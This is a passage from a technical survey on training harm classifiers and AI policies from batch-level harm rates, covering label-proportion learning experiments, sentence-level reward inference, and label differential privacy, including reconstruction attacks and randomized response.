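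Some harm is discovered only later, when a user complains or an investigator traces an incident back to an AI answer. A developer may see how many complaints arrive each day without knowing which version of the policy caused them. Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) study this problem in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, using the example of advertisements whose sales are reported days later as a single total. Their method shows each advertisement for a long stretch, so that most of the sales reported in that stretch come from that advertisement, and drops the ones that are clearly worse. They remark that a learner that could only observe would have no hope of working out how much each advertisement earned.

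If the learner knows the average delay and the delays have a known and not too large upper limit, the regret is of the same order as when the learner is told which advertisement produced each sale. It exceeds the regret with immediate feedback by roughly the number of options times the average delay, however long the learning lasts. In simulations with two options and 250,000 rounds, the method's regret settled at a constant multiple of the regret when the learner is told which option produced each reward. For policy versions, the same approach means running one version at a time for much longer than complaints usually take to arrive. If the average delay is three days and each version runs for 60 days, only about a twentieth of the complaints in each period belong to the previous version, provided the two versions cause harm at similar rates.

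## Experiments with individual labels withheld

Researchers can measure how much worse a classifier performs when it learns from batch averages by hiding individual labels they already have. They take a dataset in which every example has a label, divide it into batches, and replace the labels in each batch with their average. They train a classifier on the averages and test it on single examples it has not seen. These tests are relevant to the goal of recognising harm in general, although the hidden labels nearly always concern something else, such as whether a photograph shows an animal.

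### Larger batches and fewer reports

Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested their 2025 loss on four yes-or-no tasks, using random batches of every power of two from 1 to 512:

| Task | Training examples | Reports at k = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Even or odd handwritten digit (MNIST) | 60,000 | 117 |
| Animal or vehicle in a small photograph (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 97 |
| Simulated particle collision with or without a Higgs boson | 10,990,000 | 21,464 |
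| Census record with an income above or below $50,000 | 32,561 | 63 |

The experiments compared the proposed loss with EasyLLP, the debiased loss of Li and colleagues, and two versions of proportion matching, repeating every run ten times with new batches. The proposed loss gave the highest accuracy at every batch size. The other methods did reasonably well with small batches but were far less accurate than the proposed loss with large ones. The gap was widest when training made only a few passes through the data. With batches of 64, all the methods scored above 80% on the animal task, where always answering "animal" would score 60%.

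Because the dataset has a fixed size, doubling the batch size makes each report harder to interpret and also halves the number of reports. CIFAR-10 yields 3,125 reports in batches of 16 but only 97 in batches of 512. In theory, when the loss has low variance, accuracy should fall mainly because there are fewer reports. A developer who can generate more outputs can keep the number of reports constant, so the falling curves probably exaggerate how much accuracy that developer would lose by using large batches.

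Applebaum and colleagues extended the range to batches of 2,048 and measured log loss. They added a task with rarer positives, telling cats from the other nine classes in CIFAR-10. Each batch kept the same members throughout training, because regrouping the examples and averaging their labels again would gradually reveal the individual labels.

Proportion matching had the lowest loss in small batches. In larger ones the centred loss did better on every task except the digits, which are so easy that proportion matching stayed ahead. With batches of 2,048, no method learnt anything useful on these datasets. This is unsurprising for the photographs, since 50,000 images make only 24 such batches. But the Higgs data provide more than 5,000 reports, which in theory are worth roughly 5,000 individual labels. Either the constants left out of the theory are large, or the training wasted much of the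 information. Each update covered 4,096 examples, and so used only two reports.

The paper also includes a more realistic test, on a stream of 37 million advertisements that the company Criteo showed over seven days. Clicks were the hidden labels, and the model had to predict each chunk of records before training on it. As before, proportion matching did well with small batches, and the centred loss did much better with large ones. With batches of 2,048, the centred loss stayed ahead throughout the stream.

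### Training on guessed labels

*Learning from Label Proportions with Dual-proportion Constraints* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a second step to proportion matching. For each batch, the method uses the classifier's current predictions to find the most probable set of individual labels that exactly matches the reported counts. The classifier then trains on these guesses as if they were real labels. This step would be simple with harm labels: if a batch were reported to contain three harmful outputs, the three that the classifier scores as most likely to be harmful would be labeled 1 and the rest 0. With ten or a hundred classes, the step requires a network-flow algorithm.

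Two precautions limit the damage from wrong guesses. The classifier trains only on guesses to which it assigns a probability of at least 60%. It also guesses each label from a lightly altered copy of the image and then trains to predict the same label from a heavily distorted copy, which makes it less likely to rely on incidental details.

The batches in this paper are random, and each report gives the share of every class. The figures are percentages of test images labelled correctly:

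| Data | Method | k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 | Every label known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Proportion matching | 91.6 | 88.6 | 79.8 | 65.0 | 96.1 |
| | With guessed labels | 96.0 | 95.9 | 95.5 | 94.5 | 96.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Proportion matching | 71.3 | 69.9 | 53.6 | 25.9 | 79.9 |
| | With guessed labels | 80.3 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 73.3 | 79.9 |
| miniImageNet (100 classes) | Proportion matching | 64.5 | 55.4 | 27.6 | 9.1 | 74.0 |
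| | With guessed labels | 66.9 | 59.5 | 38.6 | 19.0 | 74.0 |

On CIFAR-10 with k = 128, a classifier that saw only 390 reports came within two percentage points of one that saw 50,000 labels. The theoretical guarantee for 390 reports is only about as good as for 390 labels, but it has to hold for the hardest patterns, and photographs of horses are an easy one. They look alike, so once the classifier can roughly recognize a horse, training on the counts corrects most of its remaining mistakes. On CIFAR-100 with batches of 16, the classifier trained on batches scored slightly higher than the one trained on every label, so some of its accuracy probably comes from the way it trains on distorted copies.

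The method performs much worse on miniImageNet, which has fewer and more varied images. It relies on the classifier's guesses, and with 100 classes and few reports, the classifier is too inaccurate at first to make useful ones.

Training on guessed labels can fail completely when the guesses don't have to match the reported counts, because a classifier that trains on its own mistakes can become more certain of them. SoftMatch, one of the comparison methods, combines proportion matching with guesses of this kind. On CIFAR-100 it scored 80.1% with batches of 16 and 2.4% with batches of 32.

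### When batches are not random

Two other papers from 2026 test batches that depend on content: Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Label Proportions via Proportional Value Classification*, and the moment-matching paper by Ma and colleagues. Both form batches of up to 128 images in three ways:

- Random batches ignore content.
- Cluster batches draw on groups of similar-looking images, with most of a batch usually coming from a few groups.
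- Share-first batches begin with a randomly drawn share for each class, and images of each class then fill the batch to match.

Proportional value classification is a fast way to fit the probability of each possible count of harmful outputs in a batch, instead of the average count. If a classifier gives two outputs harm probabilities of 30% and 80%, it implies a 14% chance that neither is harmful, a 62% chance that one is and a 24% chance that both are. Training raises the probability of the reported count. Ma and colleagues do this for one class at a time, and the computation their algorithm needs grows only slightly faster than the batch size.

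The moment-matching paper gives these average accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, over batches of 16, 32, 64 and 128:

| Method | Random | Cluster | Share-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment matching | 84.2 | 87.7 | 82.3 |
| Whole-count fitting | 82.7 | 83.0 | 82.3 |
| Debiased loss of Li and colleagues | 81.7 | 84.4 | 77.0 |
| Proportion matching | 79.7 | 86.0 | 72.0 |
| Centred loss | 34.9 | 10.9 | 33.0 |
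| EasyLLP | 29.4 | 10.9 | 34.5 |

EasyLLP and the centred loss fall to chance in cluster batches, as theory predicts for methods that assume random batches. The grouping hardly affects whole-count fitting. Proportion matching does better in cluster batches than in random ones. On CIFAR-100 with batches of 128, it scored 5.2% when the batches were share-first, 17.7% when they were random and 46.1% when they came from clusters.

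The results probably depend on how much the batches differ from one another. Cluster batches have very different mixes of classes, which gives the learner more contrast between reports. Share-first batches can be more alike than random ones, because the random draw in the moment-matching paper keeps the shares close to equal. If each batch follows its drawn shares exactly, the number of images of a given CIFAR-10 class in a share-first batch of 32 typically differs from its average by about 1, compared with 1.7 in a random batch. Proportion matching scored 70.4% on the share-first batches of that size and 90.1% on the random ones. In batches of 128, the typical difference is 3.8 for share-first batches and 3.4 for random ones, and accuracy was slightly higher on the share-first batches, at 61.4% against 60.0%. On CIFAR-100, share-first batches of 128 vary less than half as much as random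 ones, which fits the low score of 5.2%.

For harm reports, this means grouping by user or topic could help a developer if harm rates differ between the groups and the method doesn't assume random batches. Learning would be harder if a platform gave every batch the same mix of users and topics.

### Why unbiased losses collapsed

EasyLLP and the centred loss did badly even on random batches, although both estimate the loss on single examples correctly on average. The reason is that a large network can exploit corrected labels outside the range from 0 to 1. Take a batch whose outputs all have a corrected label of −0.98, as in the earlier example. If the classifier gives one of them a harm probability f, the estimated log loss is

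0.98 ln f − 1.98 ln(1 − f)

which falls without limit as f approaches zero. A network with enough capacity to memorise the batch can push f towards zero for every output in it. Its training loss then keeps improving while it learns nothing about harm. Ma and colleagues observed this collapse, with classifiers that ended up giving every image the same label.

The proportional-value paper makes it possible to separate this problem from the problem of non-random batches. Its comparisons include EasyLLP with *flooding*, a technique that stops the training loss from falling below a set floor. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in ten classes, batches of 64 gave these accuracies:

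| Method | Random batches | Cluster batches |
|---|---|---|
| EasyLLP | 68.1% | 10.0% |
| EasyLLP with flooding | 79.2% | 46.9% |
| Whole-count fitting | 89.3% | 89.2% |

Flooding prevents the complete collapse on cluster batches, but accuracy is still 32 points lower than on random batches. Most of that gap presumably comes from the corrected labels, which are wrong when the rest of the batch depends on content.

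These results seem to contradict those of Applebaum and colleagues, who found the centred loss better than proportion matching in large batches, but the experiments differed. Applebaum and colleagues trained small networks with two labels and tried 16 learning rates for each method and batch size. Ma and colleagues trained larger networks with ten labels for 500 passes and used a single initial learning rate for every method except whole-count fitting. Many passes give a network more opportunity to memorise batches. The centred loss did well in the advertising test, where the model was trained on a stream of records and had far less opportunity to memorise batches. A developer with a steady supply of new reports could therefore use the centred loss and avoid repeating old batches.

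Training details can matter more than the choice of method. In 2019, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues proposed a method that spreads soft labels over a batch to approximately match the report. On CIFAR-10 with random batches of 128, it scored 33.7% in the proportional-value paper and 35.0% in the moment-matching paper. The dual-proportion paper, which took its figures for competing methods from earlier work, lists 92.2%. A ranking of methods from any one of these papers is therefore tentative.

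### Rare types and real groups

In the tests above, researchers formed the batches artificially. Ma and colleagues also used microscope images of 13 types of blood cell, grouped by the patient who gave the blood. Each of the 219 identified patients supplied one batch, and the researchers divided the cells of unknown origin into 26 more. The 245 batches ranged from 1 to 207 cells, with an average of 105.

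Some cell types are much rarer than others, so the overall accuracy says little about them. *Balanced accuracy*, the counterpart of balanced error, is the share of each type that the classifier finds, averaged over the types:

| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels (Dulac-Arnold and colleagues) | 94.1% | 56.8% |
| Moment matching, eight moments | 93.9% | 70.7% |
| Whole-count fitting | 92.8% | 61.6% |
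| Moment matching, three moments | 91.9% | 53.2% |
| Proportion matching | 77.4% | 32.7% |
| Centred loss | 66.3% | 14.2% |

The classifier trained with the centred loss labelled two-thirds of the cells correctly, but compared with the 7.7% balanced accuracy of always naming one type, it had learnt little beyond which types are common. Even the method with the highest accuracy mislabelled over two-fifths of the cells in each type, on average. Using eight moments instead of three added only two points of accuracy but more than 17 points of balanced accuracy, which suggests that the higher moments mainly help with the rare types.

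Of these image tests, this one is the closest to a harm classifier, because some of its cell types are rare. But its grouping may be easier to learn from than grouping by user. A cell's type is usually visible in its picture, whoever the patient is, whereas the same answer can be harmless for one user and dangerous for another.

### From whole answers to single sentences

These experiments use text less often. Ardehaly and Culotta used label proportions to adapt text classifiers to new domains in 2016, and Chauhan and colleagues improved on a standard method for text in 2023. In 2022, Liu and colleagues treated detecting offensive language as a related problem, in which a label describes a group of items and the learner has to find which items are responsible for the label.

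*FRACTAL* (Makhija, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) applies both approaches to language model output. Each response is a batch of sentences. The learner gets one label for the whole response and has to score every sentence. The tests cover six datasets and four tasks: finding relevant passages, answering questions, summarising and mathematical reasoning.

For retrieval, the response label is the average of the sentence labels, just as a harm rate is the average of the labels in a batch. For the other tasks, it is the lowest or highest sentence label. For example, a mathematical solution is correct only if every step is correct. Similarly, one dangerous sentence is enough to make a whole response harmful.

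In one example, a user asks who the last people hanged in England were. The retrieved text has four sentences, about a gallows in a London prison, the museum that now houses it, two executions in August 1964 and an earlier execution in Scotland. The learner receives only a relevance label for the text as a whole, but the method correctly picks out the third sentence, about the 1964 executions.

Response labels alone were not enough for strong results, so Makhija and colleagues add two kinds of prior information about the sentences. One kind scores each sentence by its similarity to a relevant document. The other estimates how likely two sentences are to have the same label. Training penalizes the classifier for disagreeing with the response labels or with either kind of prior, and the weight of each prior's penalty can be adjusted.

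The method then turns the classifier's scores into definite labels that agree with the response label, and trains a new classifier on them. If a solution is correct, every step is labelled correct. If it is wrong, the steps that the classifier rates as correct get that label and the rest are labelled as errors. If the classifier rates every step as correct, the step with the lowest score is labelled as the error. This is the same idea as the guessed labels for images. In tests that removed one component at a time, the priors and the definite labels each improved the results significantly.

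Over nearly 2,000 experiments, the method at best reached 93% of the performance of a classifier trained on a label for every sentence, with about a tenth as many labels. Typical results were lower. The task was also easier than learning from a batch of unrelated outputs, because a response has only a few sentences, all about the same question, and the learner can often compare them with a source document. For harm, an existing moderation model could supply the prior, but the new classifier might then miss the same harms that model misses.

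### Training a policy

In the FRACTAL experiments, Makhija and colleagues also trained a policy for mathematical reasoning, using the inferred scores for single steps as rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback. This improved performance by five percentage points over training with one reward for the whole response. The result supports inferring finer labels from coarse ones and then using them as rewards, at least when the coarse label covers a few steps of one solution.

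*Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward* (2025) studies agents that receive one reward for a stretch of consecutive steps. It trains a network to divide that reward among the steps, using an attention mechanism so that the estimate for each step can depend on the others. Agents that learn from these divided rewards do better than agents trained with earlier ways of dividing them. However, the steps belong to a single trajectory, so the network can use their order and context to identify which one earned the reward, whereas a batch of answers to unrelated prompts has no such order or context.

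These experiments show that classifiers can often recover individual labels from proportions, and that inferred labels can improve a policy. None of them trains a language model on the harm rates of batches of separate outputs. They also don't test whether the shared-reward gradient works for a large language model, or whether a harm classifier fitted to batch rates remains reliable once a policy starts to optimise against it.

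Researchers could test the theory directly without new human labels by using an existing harm detector as the judge. They would sample answers from a policy, then train one copy of the policy on the detector's individual verdicts and another on only the average verdict for each batch. If the theory is right, the averages from 1,000 batches of 100 answers should be about as useful for a training step as 1,000 individual verdicts. The researchers would also have to measure how often each copy refuses harmless requests.

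### From balanced classes to rare harm

The image experiments with ten classes give the learner far more information per report than a harm rate would. The ten class counts for 128 random CIFAR-10 images together carry about 33 bits, while a harm rate for 128 outputs carries about 2 bits when 1% of outputs are harmful. Telling two classes apart takes less information than telling ten apart, but it may not take 16 times less. A learner given harm rates would also have fewer examples of the class it must identify. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of horses, while 50,000 outputs at a base rate of 1% include only 500 harmful ones, and those may have little in common.

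The two-label tests more closely resemble learning from a harm rate, but positives are common in nearly all of them. Even in the cat-recognition task, one example in ten is positive. Results on that task support the centred loss in large batches, but 10% is still well above the harm rate a developer would hope to see in a deployed policy.

Pushing every prediction towards 0% or 100% usually helps when almost everyone agrees on the label, as with photographs of horses, but it can make predictions worse when people disagree about what is harmful. Suppose the classifier has correctly learnt that the dose answers are harmful 40% of the time. The dual-proportion method accepts only guesses with a probability of at least 60%, so it would ignore every guess that a dose answer is harmful and accept every guess that one is harmless. Training on the accepted guesses would lower the classifier's estimate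 of harm, and only the proportion-matching step would push it back up. Whole-count fitting and moment matching are safer here because, with enough data, no other probabilities fit the reports better than the true ones.

The researchers also had test results that a developer would lack. Busa-Fekete and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the best accuracy on labelled test examples. Applebaum and colleagues reported the lowest test loss over all learning rates and lengths of training, and the moment-matching paper reported the best test score from each run. A developer who sees only batch rates can't tell which version of a classifier is best at classifying individual outputs. Matching the rates of new batches is weak evidence of this ability, since a classifier that gives every output the base rate can come close.

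The unbiased losses might be more useful for this choice than for training. EasyLLP or the centred loss would estimate a classifier's error on single outputs without individual labels, using random batches held out of training so that the classifier cannot have memorised them. With a few hundred reports, the estimate may be too noisy to separate similar classifiers. Where privacy rules allow it, a small sample of individually labelled outputs would be a better check, provided it includes enough harmful ones. At a base rate of 1%, a developer would need to label about 5,000 random outputs to find 50 harmful ones.

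## Privacy: what batch rates conceal and what they leak

A developer who collects batch rates wants to learn general facts, such as that 40% of answers about doses are harmful. That figure would barely change if any one user's conversation were missing from the data. The usual privacy reason for reporting only rates is to avoid revealing that a particular user received a harmful answer. Revealing this can damage the user, since a harmful answer may mean that the user asked for something forbidden.

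Knowing which kinds of answers tend to be harmful makes individual labels easier to guess. In the earlier batch of four, the general pattern alone gives the dose answer a 40% chance of being harmful, and the reported rate raises that to about 96%. The feedback is meant to teach the general pattern, so the 40% estimate is an intended result, but the rise to 96% leaks information about one conversation.

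Hiding the label matters most when the label depends on something the text doesn't show, such as the user's age or a later complaint. Hiding the label of an obviously dangerous answer protects nobody if the developer can already read the answer.

### k-anonymity and differential privacy

If batches don't overlap and each covers at least k people, every reported rate is shared by at least k people. *PriorBoost* (Javanmard, Fahrbach and Mirrokni, 2024) describes this as *k-anonymity*, meaning nobody can tell a person's record apart from at least k − 1 others. For AI outputs, k has to be the number of people, not the number of outputs, because the rate for a batch of 100 answers to the same user reveals that user's harm rate.

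k-anonymity limits how small the group can be, but not what a report reveals about it. If all 100 outputs in a batch are harmful, the report gives away everyone's label. And someone who already knows 99 of the labels can always work out the last one by subtraction.

*Label differential privacy* is a guarantee about the procedure that produces the reports. Take two logs with the same texts that differ in a single harm label. The procedure is ε-label-differentially private if, for any such pair of logs and any set S of possible reports,

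P(reports in S, given one log) ≤ e^ε × P(reports in S, given the other)

The reports can change the odds that a given output is harmful by a factor of at most e^ε, whatever else the reader knows, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.72, so a 1% chance of harm can rise to 2.7% at most. The chance that the dose answer in the batch of four was harmful could have risen from 40% to at most 64%, not to 96%.

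Exact harm rates don't satisfy label differential privacy for any ε. Changing one label from 0 to 1 adds one to the total number of harmful outputs, so two logs that differ only in that label can never produce the same reports. Brahmbhatt, Saket and colleagues point out in *Label Differential Privacy via Aggregation* (2023) that random batches also fail. Shuffling the outputs doesn't help because it leaves the total unchanged.

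### Rates of 0% and 100%

A harm rate of 0% or 100% reveals every label in the batch. If 1% of outputs are harmful, about 90% of random batches of 10 contain no harmful outputs, as do about 37% of batches of 100. A log of a million outputs would therefore have about 90,000 harmless batches if split into batches of 10, or about 3,700 if split into batches of 100.

A report of no harm usually doesn't hurt a batch's members, since it shows only that their answers were harmless. But if most batches are clean, a report of harm casts suspicion on everyone in the batch. When harm is unrelated to the text, the chance that a given member's output is harmful equals the reported rate. If 1% of all outputs are harmful, one harmful output in a batch of 10 raises each member's chance from 1% to 10%, and almost a tenth of such batches have at least one. In a batch of 100, one harmful output leaves each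 member's chance at 1%, and five raise it only to 5%.

Rates near 100% are very unlikely in random batches when harm is rare. They are much more likely if batches are grouped by content, for example if one batch contains only attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

### Overlapping batches

When batches overlap, subtracting one exact count from another can isolate a single output. Adding noise to the counts makes this harder, but a small amount is not enough. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved this in 2003 for a database of n zeros and ones that answers questions about how many ones a chosen subset contains. Their result, as stated in *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012), is that if the noise grows more slowly than √n, about n log n random subsets are enough to recover all but a vanishing fraction of the database.

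The attack is fast. It treats each record's value as an unknown between 0 and 1, uses linear programming to find values that fit the reported counts, and rounds them to 0 or 1.

The threshold is √n because wrong labels shift the counts by about that much. Suppose an attacker's guess mislabels 100,000 of a million outputs. For a random half of the log, its predicted count will typically be off by at least 158, which is half the square root of 100,000. If the noise is much smaller than that, a few reports are enough to rule the guess out.

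Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, carried out such an attack on Diffix, a commercial system that answered statistical questions about sensitive databases with noise added to each answer. Its maker, Aircloak, had offered prizes for successful attacks. Cohen and Nissim tried to recover the loan status of a Czech bank's clients. For each of four groups of 73 to 142 clients, they collected 3,500 counts with a typical error of 4 and recovered every client's loan status correctly. In simulations with 100 records and the same noise, accuracy passed 95% after 1,150 counts and 99% after 2,050. Aircloak later said it had fixed the weakness.

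*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) cautions that Dinur and Nissim's theory does not mean every database can be uniquely reconstructed. The attack needs many counts that cover the same records, so it fails if each output appears in only one batch. But a company can easily create overlap by accident. If it publishes harm rates for the same week by region, by topic and by product, each conversation is in three batches.

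Differential privacy can track the privacy lost over successive releases. Yu and colleagues cite the composition theorem, under which these losses add up. Three reports at ε = 1 give a total of ε = 3, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 20.

### Measuring the leak

*Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks* (Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues, 2024) measures leakage by comparing two attackers. Both see the texts and know how likely each kind of output is to be harmful, but only one sees the reports. The *additive reconstruction advantage* is how much more often the attacker with the reports guesses a label correctly. General knowledge about harm doesn't count as a leak, because both attackers have it.

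If harm is unrelated to the text, the attacker without reports always guesses the more common label and is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). The other attacker guesses the more common label in each batch. The advantage is therefore

min(p, 1 − p) − E[min(α, 1 − α)] ≤ √(p(1 − p)/k)

With a base rate of 50% and batches of 100, the bound is 5 percentage points and the actual advantage is about 4. Busa-Fekete and colleagues show that the advantage also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the batch size, when harm depends on the text.

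At a base rate of 1%, the advantage is practically zero even with batches of 10. Hardly any batch is mostly harmful, so both attackers guess "harmless" every time. Yet the reports reveal information that the average number of correct guesses doesn't capture. They show that nine batches in ten contain nothing harmful, and that each conversation in the remaining batches is at least ten times as likely to be harmful as the base rate. An investigator looking for harmful conversations could therefore skip 90% of the log.

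The *multiplicative reconstruction advantage*, which is the change in the log odds that an output is harmful, does capture it. Learning that a batch of 10 contains one harmful output raises each output's odds of being harmful elevenfold, from 1:99 to 1:9, so the advantage is ln 11, or about 2.4. Learning that a batch is clean reduces the odds to zero, so the advantage is infinite in magnitude.

Label differential privacy limits the size of this measure to ε for every output. With exact rates there is no limit, and larger batches only make extreme values rarer. Busa-Fekete and colleagues argue that an extreme value should count as a system failure, because a company with billions of batches would expose many people even if the probability for each batch were tiny. Their analysis suggests that, ignoring constants, batches of about ln(n)/(p(1 − p)) outputs make such failures unlikely in a log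 of n outputs with base rate p. For a million outputs at a base rate of 1%, that is about 1,400 outputs per batch.

### Flipping labels instead of averaging them

Randomized response protects labels without batching them. *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* (2022) traces the method to a 1965 paper by Warner. The method flips each label with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), about 27% at ε = 1, before the developer receives it.

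Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are harmful. After flipping, about 2,735 are labeled harmful, but only 73 of those are. An output labeled harmful therefore has a 2.7% chance of being harmful, which is the limit for ε = 1. Developers can still learn general patterns because they know the flipping probability. Subtracting 0.27 from each label and dividing by 0.46 gives a value that is right on average. *XMix* (2026) notes that training on such labels is equivalent to training with symmetric label noise, so methods for unreliable labels apply.

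Busa-Fekete and colleagues compared randomized response with exact batch rates and two kinds of noisy batch rates. They tested them on the Higgs data on particle collisions, where the two labels are about equally common, and on an advertising dataset in which clicks are rare. Batch sizes ranged from 1 to 512 and ε from 1/16 to 32. They measured classifier quality by the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. They measured privacy by the additive advantage and the 98th percentile of the multiplicative advantage, whose largest values can be infinite.

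At the same additive advantage, all the methods produced classifiers of similar quality. By the multiplicative measure, randomized response gave the best trade-off between privacy and quality, and its lead over exact rates was larger on the advertising data. On the collision data, exact rates from batches of 8 gave nearly the same quality as randomized response at ε = 1, but they leaked an extreme amount about a significant number of examples.

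The main objection to batching for privacy is that someone who can supply individual labels can randomly flip some of them instead. This produces a classifier that is at least as good and provides a privacy guarantee that exact batch rates lack.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to batching, because it used proportion matching to train on the rates, and newer losses do better with large batches. But a better method doesn't necessarily close the gap. In the earlier example, the centred estimate of the 40% harm rate of dose answers, from 10,000 batches of 100, had a standard error of 0.75 percentage points. Randomized response at ε = 1 on the same million outputs would have a standard error of 0.34 points.

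The case for batching is stronger where nobody can collect individual reports. *CriteoPrivateAds* (2025) describes a service in Google's Chrome browser that gave advertisers only the noisy share of positive labels in a group. Advertisers could not request flipped labels instead. Google's Recorder system likewise releases only noisy totals.

Another drawback of flipped labels is that when harm is rare, most of the individual conversations labeled harmful are harmless. At a base rate of 1% and ε = 1, 97% of them are. Anyone who obtained the file without understanding the method could badly misread it.

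### What the noise costs

A developer who has to use batches can get label differential privacy by having noise added to each report. Changing one label in a batch of k outputs changes the count of harmful outputs by 1 and the rate by 1/k. The standard method adds Laplace noise to the count, with variance 2/ε² for a privacy guarantee of ε.

With batches of 100 and a base rate of 1%, the natural variance of the count is 0.99. At ε = 1, the noise adds a variance of 2. This roughly triples the total, so the developer needs about three times as many reports for the same precision. Geometric noise, which keeps the counts as whole numbers, adds slightly less variance, 1.84.

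The same noise matters less in larger batches. With 10,000 outputs per batch, the natural variance is 99, so the noise adds only 2%. But the same log then yields a hundredth as many reports, so larger random batches don't reduce the total data needed.

The corrected label allows a direct comparison. Consider a rare kind of answer that is harmful at about the base rate of 1%. The variance of the corrected label is kp(1 − p) plus the variance of any privacy noise, and the amount of data needed is proportional to the total:

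| Feedback | Variance | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact individual labels | 0.0099 | 1 |
| Individual labels, randomized response at ε = 1 | 0.93 | 94 |
| Exact rates, batches of 100 | 0.99 | 100 |
| Individual labels, Laplace noise at ε = 1 | 2.01 | 203 |
| Noisy rates, batches of 100, Laplace noise at ε = 1 | 2.99 | 302 |

Exact rates from batches of 100 therefore need slightly more data than flipped labels and don't give the same privacy guarantee. With enough noise to give that guarantee, the rates need about three times as much data. Adding noise once per batch instead of once per output doesn't help here, because only one output in the batch is of the kind the developer is studying, and its corrected label carries all of the noise.

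Noisy counts can be negative, and rounding those up to zero creates a bias. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, rounding would make batches of 100 with no harmful outputs appear to have an average harm rate of 0.5%. If the developer keeps the negative values, the noise averages out to zero. Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that the noise then makes individual training steps in proportion matching more variable but doesn't change the average step.

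Brahmbhatt and colleagues avoid adding noise by multiplying each output's label and features by the same random weight and releasing only the weighted sums. The random weights hide individual labels as long as the features don't predict the labels too well. This works poorly when harm is rare, because even a constant prediction then has a small error. For a million outputs at a base rate of 1%, their theorem guarantees ε = 1 for at most 61 such sums. The developer would also see only weighted sums of features, not the texts.

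### Choosing the batches

Noise reduces accuracy much less when the outputs in a batch are alike. In a batch of 100 dose answers, about 40 are harmful, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. Laplace noise at ε = 1 raises that only to 5.1, because all 100 answers help to measure the same probability. The noisy count therefore estimates the harm rate with a standard error of 5.1 percentage points, compared with 10.8 for randomized response on the same answers. Here the noisy count needs less than a quarter as much data as randomized response, whereas with random batches it needed three times as much.

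This advantage depends on a trusted party who sees the true labels and adds noise to the totals, which is called the *central* model. In the *local* model, each label is randomized before it is shared. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *On Theoretical Limits of Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, compare protecting only the labels with protecting the features too. Protecting only the labels lets a learner improve much faster with more data in the local model, but in the central model it reduces the error only by a constant factor. Since the text of an AI conversation is often more sensitive than its label, this is an argument for having a trusted party protect both.

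Grouping outputs by a shared feature makes the outputs in each batch more alike. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Aggregated Data*, call these batches *curated* and prove that, for some models, training on them works as well as training on individual labels. Suppose a classifier's score is the sum of one term for the topic and another for the language. The harm rate for each topic is then enough to calculate the exact training step for the topic term, and the harm rate for each language is enough for the language term. In their experiments, classifiers trained on curated batches did as well as those trained on individual labels and better than those trained on random batches.

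But this method uses each output once per feature, so the batches overlap. With ten features and a total privacy budget of ε = 1, each report gets ε = 0.1, and the variance of its noise rises from 2 to 200. Grouping by feature can also create very small batches, which Chen and colleagues suggest removing or protecting with noise. The proof doesn't cover a classifier that reads the whole text and can't be split into separate terms.

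PriorBoost divides the data into stages and uses random batches in the first. After each stage, it uses the latest model to rank the next group of outputs by predicted label, then batches those with similar predictions. Each output is used only once. In a simulation with about a million examples, PriorBoost matched the accuracy of training on individual labels for every batch size up to 64, while accuracy with random batches fell as the batches grew.

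Without noise, batches grouped by predicted harm can leak far more than random ones. A good classifier would put the most suspicious outputs together, so a reported rate of 95% would expose nearly everyone in the batch. With Laplace noise, larger batches helped PriorBoost at every privacy level tested. With batches of 64, it performed close to its noise-free level at ε of about 0.3 and above. At ε = 1, the best batch size grew with the amount of data. These simulations had about equal numbers of positive and negative labels, so they don't show how well the method finds rare harm.

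The best batch size also depends on how the developer trains. Javanmard and colleagues' paper on aggregate responses calculated it for linear regression with a fixed privacy budget and batches of one to five. Single labels with noise were best when training was close to proportion matching, but the best size jumped straight from one to five when training mostly used the batch average as the label for every item. The extra stability of that method made up for having fewer reports, so larger batches did better because of their lower noise.

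Forming batches by their true labels reveals information about those labels through the grouping itself. In *Aggregating Data for Optimal and Private Learning*, Agarwal, Makhija and colleagues (2024) therefore add noise to both the grouping and the reports when the grouping depends on labels. They also find that such grouping can make learning worse. In simulations with 50,000 examples, exact rates and proportion matching, batches of 10 with similar labels gave an average error of 0.046, compared with 0.010 for random batches and 0.008 for batches with similar features. Grouping by features needs no extra privacy noise because it doesn't use the labels.

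## Field evidence: systems that report only aggregates

Several large companies already run systems that release counts or summaries but not individual records. The biggest are in online advertising, where companies face nearly the same learning problem as a developer who has only batch harm rates.

### Purchases without buyers

An advertising company wants to predict whether a person who clicks on an advertisement will buy something, so that it can decide how much to bid for the next advertising space. Applebaum and colleagues explain that the labels are hard to collect because the click happens on one website and the purchase on another. For years, companies connected the two with third-party cookies, small files that let them recognise the same browser on many sites. Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox now restrict these cookies and offer replacements that give advertising companies cross-site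 data only in aggregate. The company still has a full record of every click, but it learns only how many purchases followed.

This is standard LLP. A batch is the clicks from one period or one advertising campaign, and the share that led to a purchase corresponds to the harm rate. Applebaum and colleagues warn that a batch may be as large as a whole campaign. Under their guarantee, a random batch is worth about one individual label whatever its size, so one report per campaign guarantees little learning.

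Learning is even harder when one click can lead to several purchases and the report gives only the total. The error bound then grows with the square of the number of possible values. The bound often doesn't grow this way if the report shows how many clicks led to no purchases, how many to one, and so on. A developer has the same difficulty when a safety team reports average severity on a five-point scale instead of the number of outputs at each level.

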